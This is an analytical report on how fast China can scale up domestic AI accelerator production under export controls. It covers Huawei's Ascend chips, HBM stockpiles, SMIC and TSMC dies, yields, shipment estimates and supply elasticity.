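# How fast China can scale up its own AI accelerators when memory and chip yields are limited

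## What goes into an AI accelerator, and what does supply elasticity mean here?

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of its chips. Since 2022 the United States has limited which accelerators Nvidia and its rivals may sell to China and restricted the machines and parts that Chinese firms need to make their own. Chinese firms still make accelerators, led by Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, with its Ascend line. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also have their own designs.

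How fast China can increase its output of AI accelerators depends partly on money. Chinese buyers want more computing power than they can get. In most industries, a shortage like that raises prices, and producers respond by making more. Whether this happens with accelerators depends on what goes into them.

### From wafer to server

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator in 2025, starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die. Huawei designs the circuit, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints it. Cambricon also designs chips for SMIC to make, and it competes with Huawei for SMIC's production capacity.

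Lithography uses light to print the chip's pattern onto the wafer, one layer at a time. TSMC's most advanced production lines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print very fine features and which China cannot buy. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints its finest layers in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Every extra pass adds cost, time and another chance of error. SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes, both of the 7-nanometre class, rely on multipatterning. According to the research group Epoch AI, N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

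A factory's size is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter the line. Its output also depends on yield, the share of items that work at a given step. Processor yield is the share of good dies on a wafer, and it falls steeply as dies get bigger, because a large die is more likely to contain a flaw. The 910C holds two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, not far below the limit of roughly 850 for a single die. For the next generation, the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced the two dies to about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

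The memory is made on a separate production line. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so the best accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory dies stacked and placed right beside the processor. To build a stack, a manufacturer etches vertical holes through the memory dies, fills them with copper, thins the wafers to tens of microns and joins the dies, usually 8 or 12 high, with tiny solder bumps. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the main domestic source, and XMC is a smaller one. The big foreign memory firms make and stack the dies themselves. In China, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to drill and stack the wafers that CXMT produces. HBM therefore adds two more yields to track, one for the memory dies and one for the stacking.

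In the next step, a packaging firm mounts the two processor dies and eight HBM stacks on an interposer, a slab of silicon carrying dense copper wiring, and seals them into one unit. (The word "chip" on its own means this finished package.) With 16 gigabytes in each stack, the 910C has 128. Packaging yield matters because a failed package also wastes the good dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages work, so each saleable chip uses up ten stacks on average instead of eight. Patel and colleagues estimate that China's 13 million foreign stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes eight stacks per chip and no packaging losses. At 80% yield, the same stacks would make 1.3 million.

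Finally, Huawei mounts the chips in servers with ordinary processors and networking gear. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of the chips across 16 racks. Epoch AI assumes that a finished chip comes out five months after its wafer enters the production line.

Many 910Cs were not made by this all-Chinese route, and a teardown found TSMC dies and Korean HBM inside. Wherever the parts come from, one kind cannot replace another. A processor die can't be used without its HBM, so the scarcest part, the binding constraint, limits how many accelerators can be made. Huawei can redesign around a shortage, as it did with the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950 whose memory seems to be close to LPDDR, a cheaper and more plentiful type with lower bandwidth. However, the result is a different chip that is good at fewer things.

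### The export controls

Washington has aimed at every stage of that chain. These are the decisions that matter most:

- 7 October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the first broad controls. Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips. They also needed one for tools going to factories that make advanced logic at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or memory at a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nanometres or less. Applications for Chinese-owned factories would face a presumption of denial.
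- 17 October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped the test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and added a limit on performance density, roughly computing power for a given area of silicon. It covered more types of chipmaking tool, and it extended the chip controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
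- 2 December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) brought in the first controls on HBM, along with 24 more types of tool and 140 additions to the Entity List, the US register of restricted organisations. For some of the controls, companies had until 31 December to comply.
- April 2025: the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay inside the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, as Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported. About three months later the administration reversed itself and let sales resume, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
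- 15 January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the much stronger H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Sales to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips first. President Trump had announced the policy on 8 December 2025, with a 25% fee for the US government, JD Supra notes.
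- 19 November 2026: a further rule took effect on foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also made it harder for contract chipmakers to show that a design from an unapproved customer falls outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Permission to sell has led to few sales. Even after the H20 reversal, Nvidia described its data-centre chip sales to China as essentially nil in the quarter that ended in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 a senior US commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was an obstacle too. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries under its own import licences,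 but most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed products of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

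Those numbers are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a tenth of the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, a newer model. Either Nvidia booked most of that revenue outside the quarter or the Hong Kong count is too high. Either way, far fewer Nvidia chips have reached the mainland than the US government was willing to license.

When either government limits finished foreign chips, Chinese buyers have fewer alternatives, which supports the price of Huawei's Ascend chips. But limits on chipmaking tools and HBM restrict how much Huawei and its suppliers can increase production in response.

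### Supply elasticity

Economists measure the response of output to price with the supply elasticity:

supply elasticity = percentage change in quantity supplied ÷ percentage change in price

Suppose, to invent a case, that an accelerator sells for $20,000 and makers turn out 100,000 a year. The price rises 30%, to $26,000, and over the following year output rises 6%, to 106,000. The elasticity over that year is 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2. Buyers now spend $2.76 billion where they used to spend $2 billion: 38% more money for 6% more chips. At an elasticity of zero they would get no extra chips at all, and at 1 output would keep pace with price. (For changes this large the answer shifts a little with the method. Taking logarithms of the two ratios gives 0.22.)

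Supply elasticity depends on the extra output that a higher price causes, so growth on its own is not evidence of a high elasticity. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double between 2025 and 2026, but some of that growth would have happened at the old price, as engineers learned and factories planned years ago opened. A state fund may also pay for a factory regardless of the price of accelerators, and Patel and colleagues put the investment in CXMT by China's state chip fund at $2 billion. The elasticity is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what output would have been without the higher price.

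It also means little without a period attached, because the things a manufacturer can change depend on how long it has.

In the short run, about half a year, production lines and tools are fixed. Given Epoch AI's five-month lag, a wafer started after a price rise in January would not become a finished chip before June. Until then, sellers can only sell existing stock or finish dies that were waiting for memory, if they can get the memory. Otherwise, a higher price mostly affects who gets the chips.

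The medium run stretches from there to perhaps two years. Manufacturers have the same buildings but can get more accelerators from them by moving wafers from other products or by improving yield. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues found that SMIC gave a fairly small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend dies, since small phone processors made better business sense. A higher accelerator price makes Ascend dies more attractive. If processor yield rises from 40% to 50% (invented figures again), the same wafers give a quarter more working dies. Price improves yield only indirectly, by paying for engineers and test runs. Memory supply looks less elastic than logic supply over this period. CXMT had plenty of ordinary memory capacity when Patel and colleagues wrote, but it had not yet installed the tools to convert those lines to HBM.

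In the long run, firms can build new factories and fill them with new tools. Huawei has been doing this for some time, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 according to Patel and colleagues. In textbook economics, supply responds most over this span because no input is fixed, but export controls are meant to keep some inputs fixed. Chinese buyers cannot get an EUV machine at any price, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own until after 2030. DUV tools and most packaging equipment are easier to get, so long-run supply elasticity probably differs between parts of the accelerator.

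### Units, dies and H100-equivalents

Sources measure quantity differently. News reports mostly count units, meaning finished chips, while estimates of SMIC's output count dies. The conversion between them depends on the chip. The older Ascend 910B has one processor die and the 910C has two, so a million good dies could become a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs. Dies also differ in size, and a wafer yields many more of the 950's smaller dies than of the 910C's.

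To add up unlike chips, analysts use the H100-equivalent: a chip's peak computing rate divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI makes the comparison with 8-bit numbers (FP8), at which the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second. The 910C has no native FP8 mode, so Epoch AI compares the two chips at 16 bits (FP16) instead, where the H100 manages 989 trillion. The 910C's rate is about 780 trillion, and the conversion is

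780 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.79 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's totals for 2026 imply the same ratio. It estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs, together equivalent to 880,000 H100s. A 950 performs about 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so each 950 counts as 0.505 H100s and all of them as about 541,000. That leaves 339,000 for the 910Cs, or 0.79 each. Because the totals are rounded, the second decimal is uncertain.

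| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2 of about 665 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² |
| Memory | 128 GB of HBM | 128 GB, probably close to LPDDR | 96 or 144 GB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | about 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| H100-equivalents | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

By this measure Huawei's newer 950 is weaker than its older 910C, but that is partly an artefact of the measure. The H100 doubles its speed on work that runs in FP8 and the 910C does not, so for that work the 910C equals about 780 ÷ 1,979, or 0.39, of an H100, and the 950 is the stronger Huawei chip. The measure also leaves out memory, so the 950PR and the 950DT get the same score although one has two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the other, which matters a lot when a model is generating a long answer. Finally, the measure is a theoretical peak rate, so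 it doesn't reflect that Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

The choice of unit can change the elasticity. Suppose the price of accelerators rises 30% and Huawei, which had been making 100,000 910Cs a year, switches to 60,000 910Cs and 60,000 950PRs. Output rises 20% whether measured in chips or dies, so the elasticity is 0.67 and supply looks fairly responsive. Measured in H100-equivalents, output falls from about 79,000 to 78,000, so the elasticity is roughly zero.

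## How many AI accelerators does China produce each year?

Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI accelerators in 2025, roughly half of them Huawei's Ascends. The most detailed estimate for 2026 is that Huawei alone will make 1.5 million chips, though that would require very high output in the second half of the year. Huawei is privately held and does not publish how many Ascends it makes, so the totals come from market researchers, analysts who model the supply chain, a US official, and journalists' anonymous sources.

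### Estimates for Huawei

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. In September 2025, they projected that it would ship 805,000 that year, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000 in 2025. The market research firm IDC's estimate was 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

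The US government's estimate was much lower. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, told a congressional hearing that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him giving that number as an upper limit, with "production capacity for 2025" being "at or below 200,000". He also warned Congress not to take comfort from the estimate.

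In late September 2025, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans as saying the company aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. Huawei also planned to raise output of all Ascends to as many as 1.6 million dies, according to the story, which The Japan Times reprinted. CryptoRank's *Huawei to double AI chip output in 2026, targeting 1.6 million dies* puts the comparable 2025 figure at about 1 million. Bloomberg's sources said the projections include dies Huawei already had in stock and rely on the company's internal yield estimates, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

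By the following March, the plan centred on the new 950PR. RTHK (2026), citing two insiders, reported that Huawei intended to ship around 750,000 of them during the year. IDC has since found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators from January to June 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

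| Year | Source and date | Figure | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | Ascends shipped | Analysts' estimate, with TSMC and SMIC dies |
| 2025 | Kessler, in Bloomberg Law, June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity | Government assessment, no method given |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped | Projection from supplies of dies and HBM |
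| 2025 | Bloomberg, in The Japan Times, September 2025 | about 300,000 | 910Cs only | Unnamed sources; half the 2026 plan |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, in CryptoRank, September 2025 | about 1 million | Dies, including stock | Unnamed sources |
| 2025 | IDC, in Khaleej Times, 2026 | 812,000 | Ascends shipped in China | Market researcher's count |
| 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Ascends produced | Analysts' estimate |
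| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM | Forecast from CXMT's HBM output |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, in The Japan Times, September 2025 | 600,000 | 910Cs planned | Unnamed sources |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, in The Japan Times, September 2025 | up to 1.6 million | Dies planned, including stock | Unnamed sources |
| 2026 | RTHK, March 2026 | 750,000 | 950PR shipments planned | Two unnamed insiders |
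| 2026, first half | IDC, in TechNode, October 2026 | 572,000 | Ascends shipped in China | Market researcher's count |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal, in Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend shipments expected by Huawei | Press report |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascends produced | Model of each memory supply |

### Why the figures for 2025 disagree

Three of the totals for 2025 are within 2% of each other, but two of them share an input. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both start from the same figure of 13 million foreign HBM stacks, so an error in that number could affect both totals. IDC's total is a better check because a different kind of firm produced it after the year had ended, and it is within 1% of the total Patel and colleagues projected in September.

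Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei made, while IDC estimates how many it shipped in China. A chip that Huawei finishes in December and delivers in February counts toward the first year in Epoch AI's figures and the second in IDC's. This seems to have made little difference for 2025, but it could matter more in 2026, when Huawei is switching products and may build up stock before it delivers.

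Kessler's ceiling is much harder to reconcile with IDC's count, which is that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 Ascends in the first six months of 2025. Shipments had therefore passed his full-year figure by the end of June, the month he testified. Some of those chips may have been made in 2024, but his ceiling could hold only if a great many of them were.

Huawei's revenue also fits sales of 812,000 chips better than 200,000. Its AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to unnamed sources in a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). That is an average price of about $9,200 for 812,000 chips. For 200,000 chips, the average would be $37,500, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's far more powerful B300.

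Perhaps Kessler was counting only what China could make with its own parts. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls, and Patel and colleagues include chips made from them. That would explain some of the gap, but Kessler did not describe his method. Patel and colleagues also think 200,000 is far too low even if only SMIC's dies are counted. They estimate that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies a year with only a small part of its advanced capacity.

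A million dies make far fewer than a million finished chips, though. Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei could get enough dies for 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 but would finish only 805,000 for lack of HBM, leaving the remaining dies in storage. Estimates based on SMIC's output will therefore be higher than estimates based on deliveries to customers.

The figures from Bloomberg's sources also imply a different mix of products. If Huawei made 300,000 910Cs in 2025, they used 600,000 of its million dies. The other 400,000 would make at most 400,000 single-die 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 chips, which is close to the other estimates. But the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues projected would need 1.3 million dies, and the remaining 152,000 Ascends would bring the total to nearly 1.5 million. The estimates therefore roughly agree on how many chips Huawei shipped in 2025 but differ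 widely on how many dies those chips contained. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had struggled for much of that year to get the 910C to customers, which would fit with it shipping more 910Bs than Patel and colleagues expected.

### What the 1.5 million for 2026 consists of

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on what memory Huawei could get and which chip each kind would fit. The total is a median. In the breakdown below, each 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100 and each 950 as 0.505.

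| Chip | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM, probably from CXMT | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 339,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's forecast, or 16%, carry Chinese HBM, and they supply 14% of the computing power. Patel and colleagues had forecast a similar number, 250,000 to 300,000, for Huawei without foreign HBM. The two forecasts differ more in gigabytes of HBM, because Patel and colleagues assumed 910Cs with 128 GB each and Epoch AI assumes 950DTs with 96 GB. Most of the gap between the two totals arises because Epoch AI also counts 510,000 chips with foreign HBM and 750,000 without HBM.

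Some of these rows are much better supported than others. Epoch AI took the figure of 750,000 950PRs from press coverage of Huawei's plans, not from its own model. The figure matches what RTHK's two insiders said, and Epoch AI judged that CXMT made enough LPDDR to support it. So half the total is a company target disclosed by anonymous sources. Epoch AI also notes that its median agrees with the Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both numbers rely on Huawei's own expectations.

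The 910C row is inferred from Huawei's leftover Korean memory, plus an estimate of what it smuggled in 2025. The figure of 240,000 950DTs relies on Epoch AI's estimate of CXMT's and XMC's output of usable HBM in the first year of a difficult production ramp. The last 80,000 chips are the least certain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario.

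Even the full 1.5 million chips would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to about 23 million H100s. Huawei would have about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and less than 4% of its computing power, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

Bloomberg's sources were counting dies, so their figure of 1.6 million does not confirm the estimate of 1.5 million chips. All the chips in Epoch AI's mix hold two dies each, so 1.5 million of them would need 3 million working dies, before any packaging losses. With 1.6 million dies, Huawei could make at most 800,000 such chips, which would cover the 600,000 910Cs in the plan and 200,000 other two-die chips.

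The most likely reason for the difference is that Huawei changed its plan. When Bloomberg's sources spoke, the 950PR was still months from mass production. Huawei later planned to ship 750,000 of them, which would use 1.5 million dies. That is nearly as many dies as in the entire earlier programme, though they are smaller than the 910C's. Huawei also seems to be making fewer 910Cs than it intended, if Epoch AI's figure of 430,000 is right.

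### How 2026 has gone so far

Huawei shipped 572,000 Ascends in the first half of 2026, according to IDC, nearly double the little over 300,000 it shipped in the first half of 2025. Most of that growth had happened by the end of 2025. Huawei shipped 812,000 Ascends in all of 2025, so it must have shipped about 500,000 in the second half, and shipments then rose about 14% in the first half of 2026. To reach 1.5 million for 2026, Huawei would have to ship about 928,000 between July and December, 62% more than in the first half.

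Huawei's shipments might start slowly in 2026 and rise sharply late in the year. Insiders cited by RTHK said from the start that the 950PR would reach full shipments only in the second half, and Huawei planned to launch the 950DT in the fourth quarter. A delay of a few months would therefore push a large number of chips into 2027.

The first-half figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's memory estimate. If few 950PRs had shipped by June, most of the 572,000 chips must have been older models, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei has enough memory for only 430,000 910Cs in the whole year. Some of the chips may have been 910Bs, or 910Cs that Huawei finished in late 2025. The 950PR may also have arrived sooner than the insiders expected. Or Huawei may have more foreign HBM than Epoch AI assumes, in which case the year's total could be higher.

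In September 2026, Huawei announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "supernodes", its name for large linked systems (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If each is a CloudMatrix with 384 chips, these systems alone contain at least 384,000 910Cs, and Huawei also sells the chip in smaller servers. Huawei made the claim at a sales event, but the figure is consistent with the higher estimates for 2025.

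Huawei's revenue is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's production estimate for 2026. In April, according to Reuters, the Financial Times's sources said Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI-chip revenue for the year based on existing orders, most of them for the 950PR. Spread across the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make, that averages $8,000 each. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so the 320,000 units it expects would bring in $6.4 billion. The other 1.18 million chips would then have to sell for about $4,700 each, around half the 2025 average. More likely, either the $12 billion leaves out most of the 950DTs, which Huawei had not yet launched, or Huawei will ship fewer chips in 2026 than Epoch AI thinks it will make.

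DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with a research arm, forecast in April 2026 that Chinese makers would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators that year and that Huawei would ship more than half of them, or at least 1.06 million. If Huawei ships as many in the second half as in the first, its total will be 1.14 million. A Huawei total between 1.1 and 1.5 million therefore seems reasonable, though reaching the top of that range requires both versions of the 950 to arrive on time.

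### The other Chinese makers

IDC is the best source for everyone else because it counts all makers the same way. Its figures for 2025 appear in Khaleej Times and in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. For the first half of 2026, IDC published exact numbers for Huawei and Nvidia, and TechNode gives the other makers' shares. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary of the IDC report by the investment firm AdValorem, puts the total at 2.008 million accelerators. Dividing Nvidia's shipments by its share gives a consistent total. The approximate figures below are a rounded share multiplied by a total, so those for 2026 could be off by 10,000 either way.

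| Maker | Shipped in China, 2025 | Shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | no figure |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | no figure |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 |
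| All makers | about 4 million | 2.008 million |

IDC counts every card equally, so a small inference card counts as much as a 910C. This probably explains why DIGITIMES, which counts only high-end accelerators, reports a much smaller market. Its figure of 2.123 million from Chinese makers for 2026 is a 136% increase, which implies only 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million cards of all kinds. A large part of China's output is evidently not high-end.

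The Nvidia row also needs some caution. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, points out that IDC does not specify which products make up Nvidia's share. It is hard to see how 678,000 Nvidia accelerators reached China in six months when a US official said in July that very few H200s had been delivered. Much of the count may be older, weaker models or chips that came in through unofficial channels.

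Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has said that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, though he conceded that Nvidia's share is difficult to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). IDC's first-half figures do not support his claim, since they put Nvidia about 100,000 units ahead. Chinese makers as a group outsold Nvidia, however. The five in the table with first-half figures had 47% of the market, and the smaller ones very probably take the total past half. That would fit with the July article *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

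T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, is a clear second among the Chinese makers, with about a third of Huawei's volume in 2025. It seems to be growing slowly, as its volume in the first half of 2026 was only slightly more than half of its 2025 total. Baidu's Kunlunxin has grown faster, from a lower base.

*Chart of the Day* (Ge, 2026) reports that Hygon's revenue rose 57.6% to about 15 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. That figure combines accelerators with ordinary server processors, so IDC's estimate of around 60,000 units in the first half is a better guide to Hygon's accelerator volume.

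The available figures give only an upper limit on shipments by Moore Threads, which, like MetaX, designs graphics-style processors (GPUs). Khaleej Times lists seven Chinese makers that together shipped about 1.51 million cards in 2025, leaving about 140,000 for all other Chinese makers, including Moore Threads and Biren. Moore Threads probably shipped fewer than 50,000, since the list should include any maker with more than 3% of the Chinese total. For the first half of 2026, AdValorem puts GPU shipments across the whole market at about 991,000, of which about 313,000 came from makers other than Nvidia, including AMD, MetaX and Moore Threads.

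Cambricon has the most ambitious reported target. It aims to deliver around 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its best chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to a Bloomberg report discussed in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. That would more than triple its 2025 output. Bloomberg also put the yield on Cambricon's largest processor dies at about 20%, so SMIC would have to make about five for every one that works.

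Cambricon had shipped about 100,000 accelerators by the end of June and would need to ship another 400,000 by December to meet the target. Its accounts show no sign of such a jump, as revenue rose 13.5% from the second quarter to the third. Cambricon will miss the target by a wide margin unless it delivers a very large number of chips in the fourth quarter.

An even higher figure has circulated among investors, that Cambricon will ship more than a million chips in 2027. At a results briefing on 26 October 2026, an investor asked whether the company had ever mentioned that figure to analysts. The chairman, Chen Tianshi, replied that it had never communicated anything of the kind, according to 可杨 (2026), *明年芯片出货超100万颗？*, in the Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily. His reply denied that the figure came from Cambricon but did not rule out shipments of that size. He told investors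 to rely on the company's official announcements, and gave no number when they asked how many Siyuan 690s it had made and sold.

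## How much of that output has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts?

Almost all the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 used foreign memory, and most of them probably contained processor dies made by TSMC. The dependence is smaller but still large in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, where the 510,000 chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the units and 43% of the computing power.

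### The TSMC dies

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Huawei got TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that did not tell TSMC it would resell them. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers this way, or about $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies they supplied.

The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a TSMC die in a 910B, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which said it had no direct business links with Huawei. Washington blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, Verdict notes, and the Commerce Department also investigated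 TSMC. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, compares the possible penalty with the $300 million that Seagate paid for shipping hard drives to Huawei. Reuters' sources said only that TSMC could face a fine, though Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote as if it were already settled.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* gives a lower count of the dies. It says government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million.

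If Huawei got 2.9 million dies from TSMC, they could have gone into every Ascend it shipped in 2024 and 2025. The chips that Patel and colleagues count for those years contain 2 to 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If one package in five fails, Huawei would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, SMIC would have had to supply at least half a million. Patel and colleagues do count some SMIC dies in their totals, but Patel, Nishball and Xie report that, as of April 2025, every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies.

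Later that year TechInsights took apart several 910Cs. All the processor dies it reported on came from TSMC, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another. TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies looked like the ones TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and that TSMC no longer made them. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it had no business relationship with the companies named in the US rules.

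Those statements could all be true, because Huawei could have bought the memory from other Chinese firms. The teardowns confirm that some 910Cs contained foreign parts, but they covered too few samples to show how many did.

### The memory stockpile

Samsung had spare HBM because it struggled for years to get Nvidia to approve the memory. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold it to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. These buyers had plenty of warning, because the US government had been signalling the HBM control for nine months before announcing it (AI Frontiers, *High-Bandwidth Memory*, 2026) and then gave companies another month to comply.

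Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the last month before the deadline. Including other suppliers and routes, they put the total at 13 million. AI Frontiers gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung, and names Baidu as a buyer alongside Huawei. Sales before the deadline did not breach the HBM control, though Huawei was already on the Entity List.

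The final month's purchases alone would be enough for 875,000 910Cs if no packages failed, more than all the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2025. AI Frontiers values them at over $1 billion, which works out to at least about $140 a stack, or $9 a gigabyte for the 16 GB stacks that Epoch AI assumes.

### How much was left at the start of 2026

Epoch AI works out what remained by subtracting the memory in finished chips from the original stock. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, which gives 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, by its estimate, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight:

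(300,000 × 4) + (610,000 × 8) = 6.08 million stacks in working chips.

At 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks to get 6.08 million into working chips. That leaves 2.8 million. The same yield applies to these, so 2.24 million would end up in working chips, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The whole calculation fits on one line:

910Cs still possible = (13 million × Huawei's share × packaging yield − 6.08 million) ÷ 8

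Nobody outside the supply chain knows Huawei's share or its packaging yield, and the answer is very sensitive to both.

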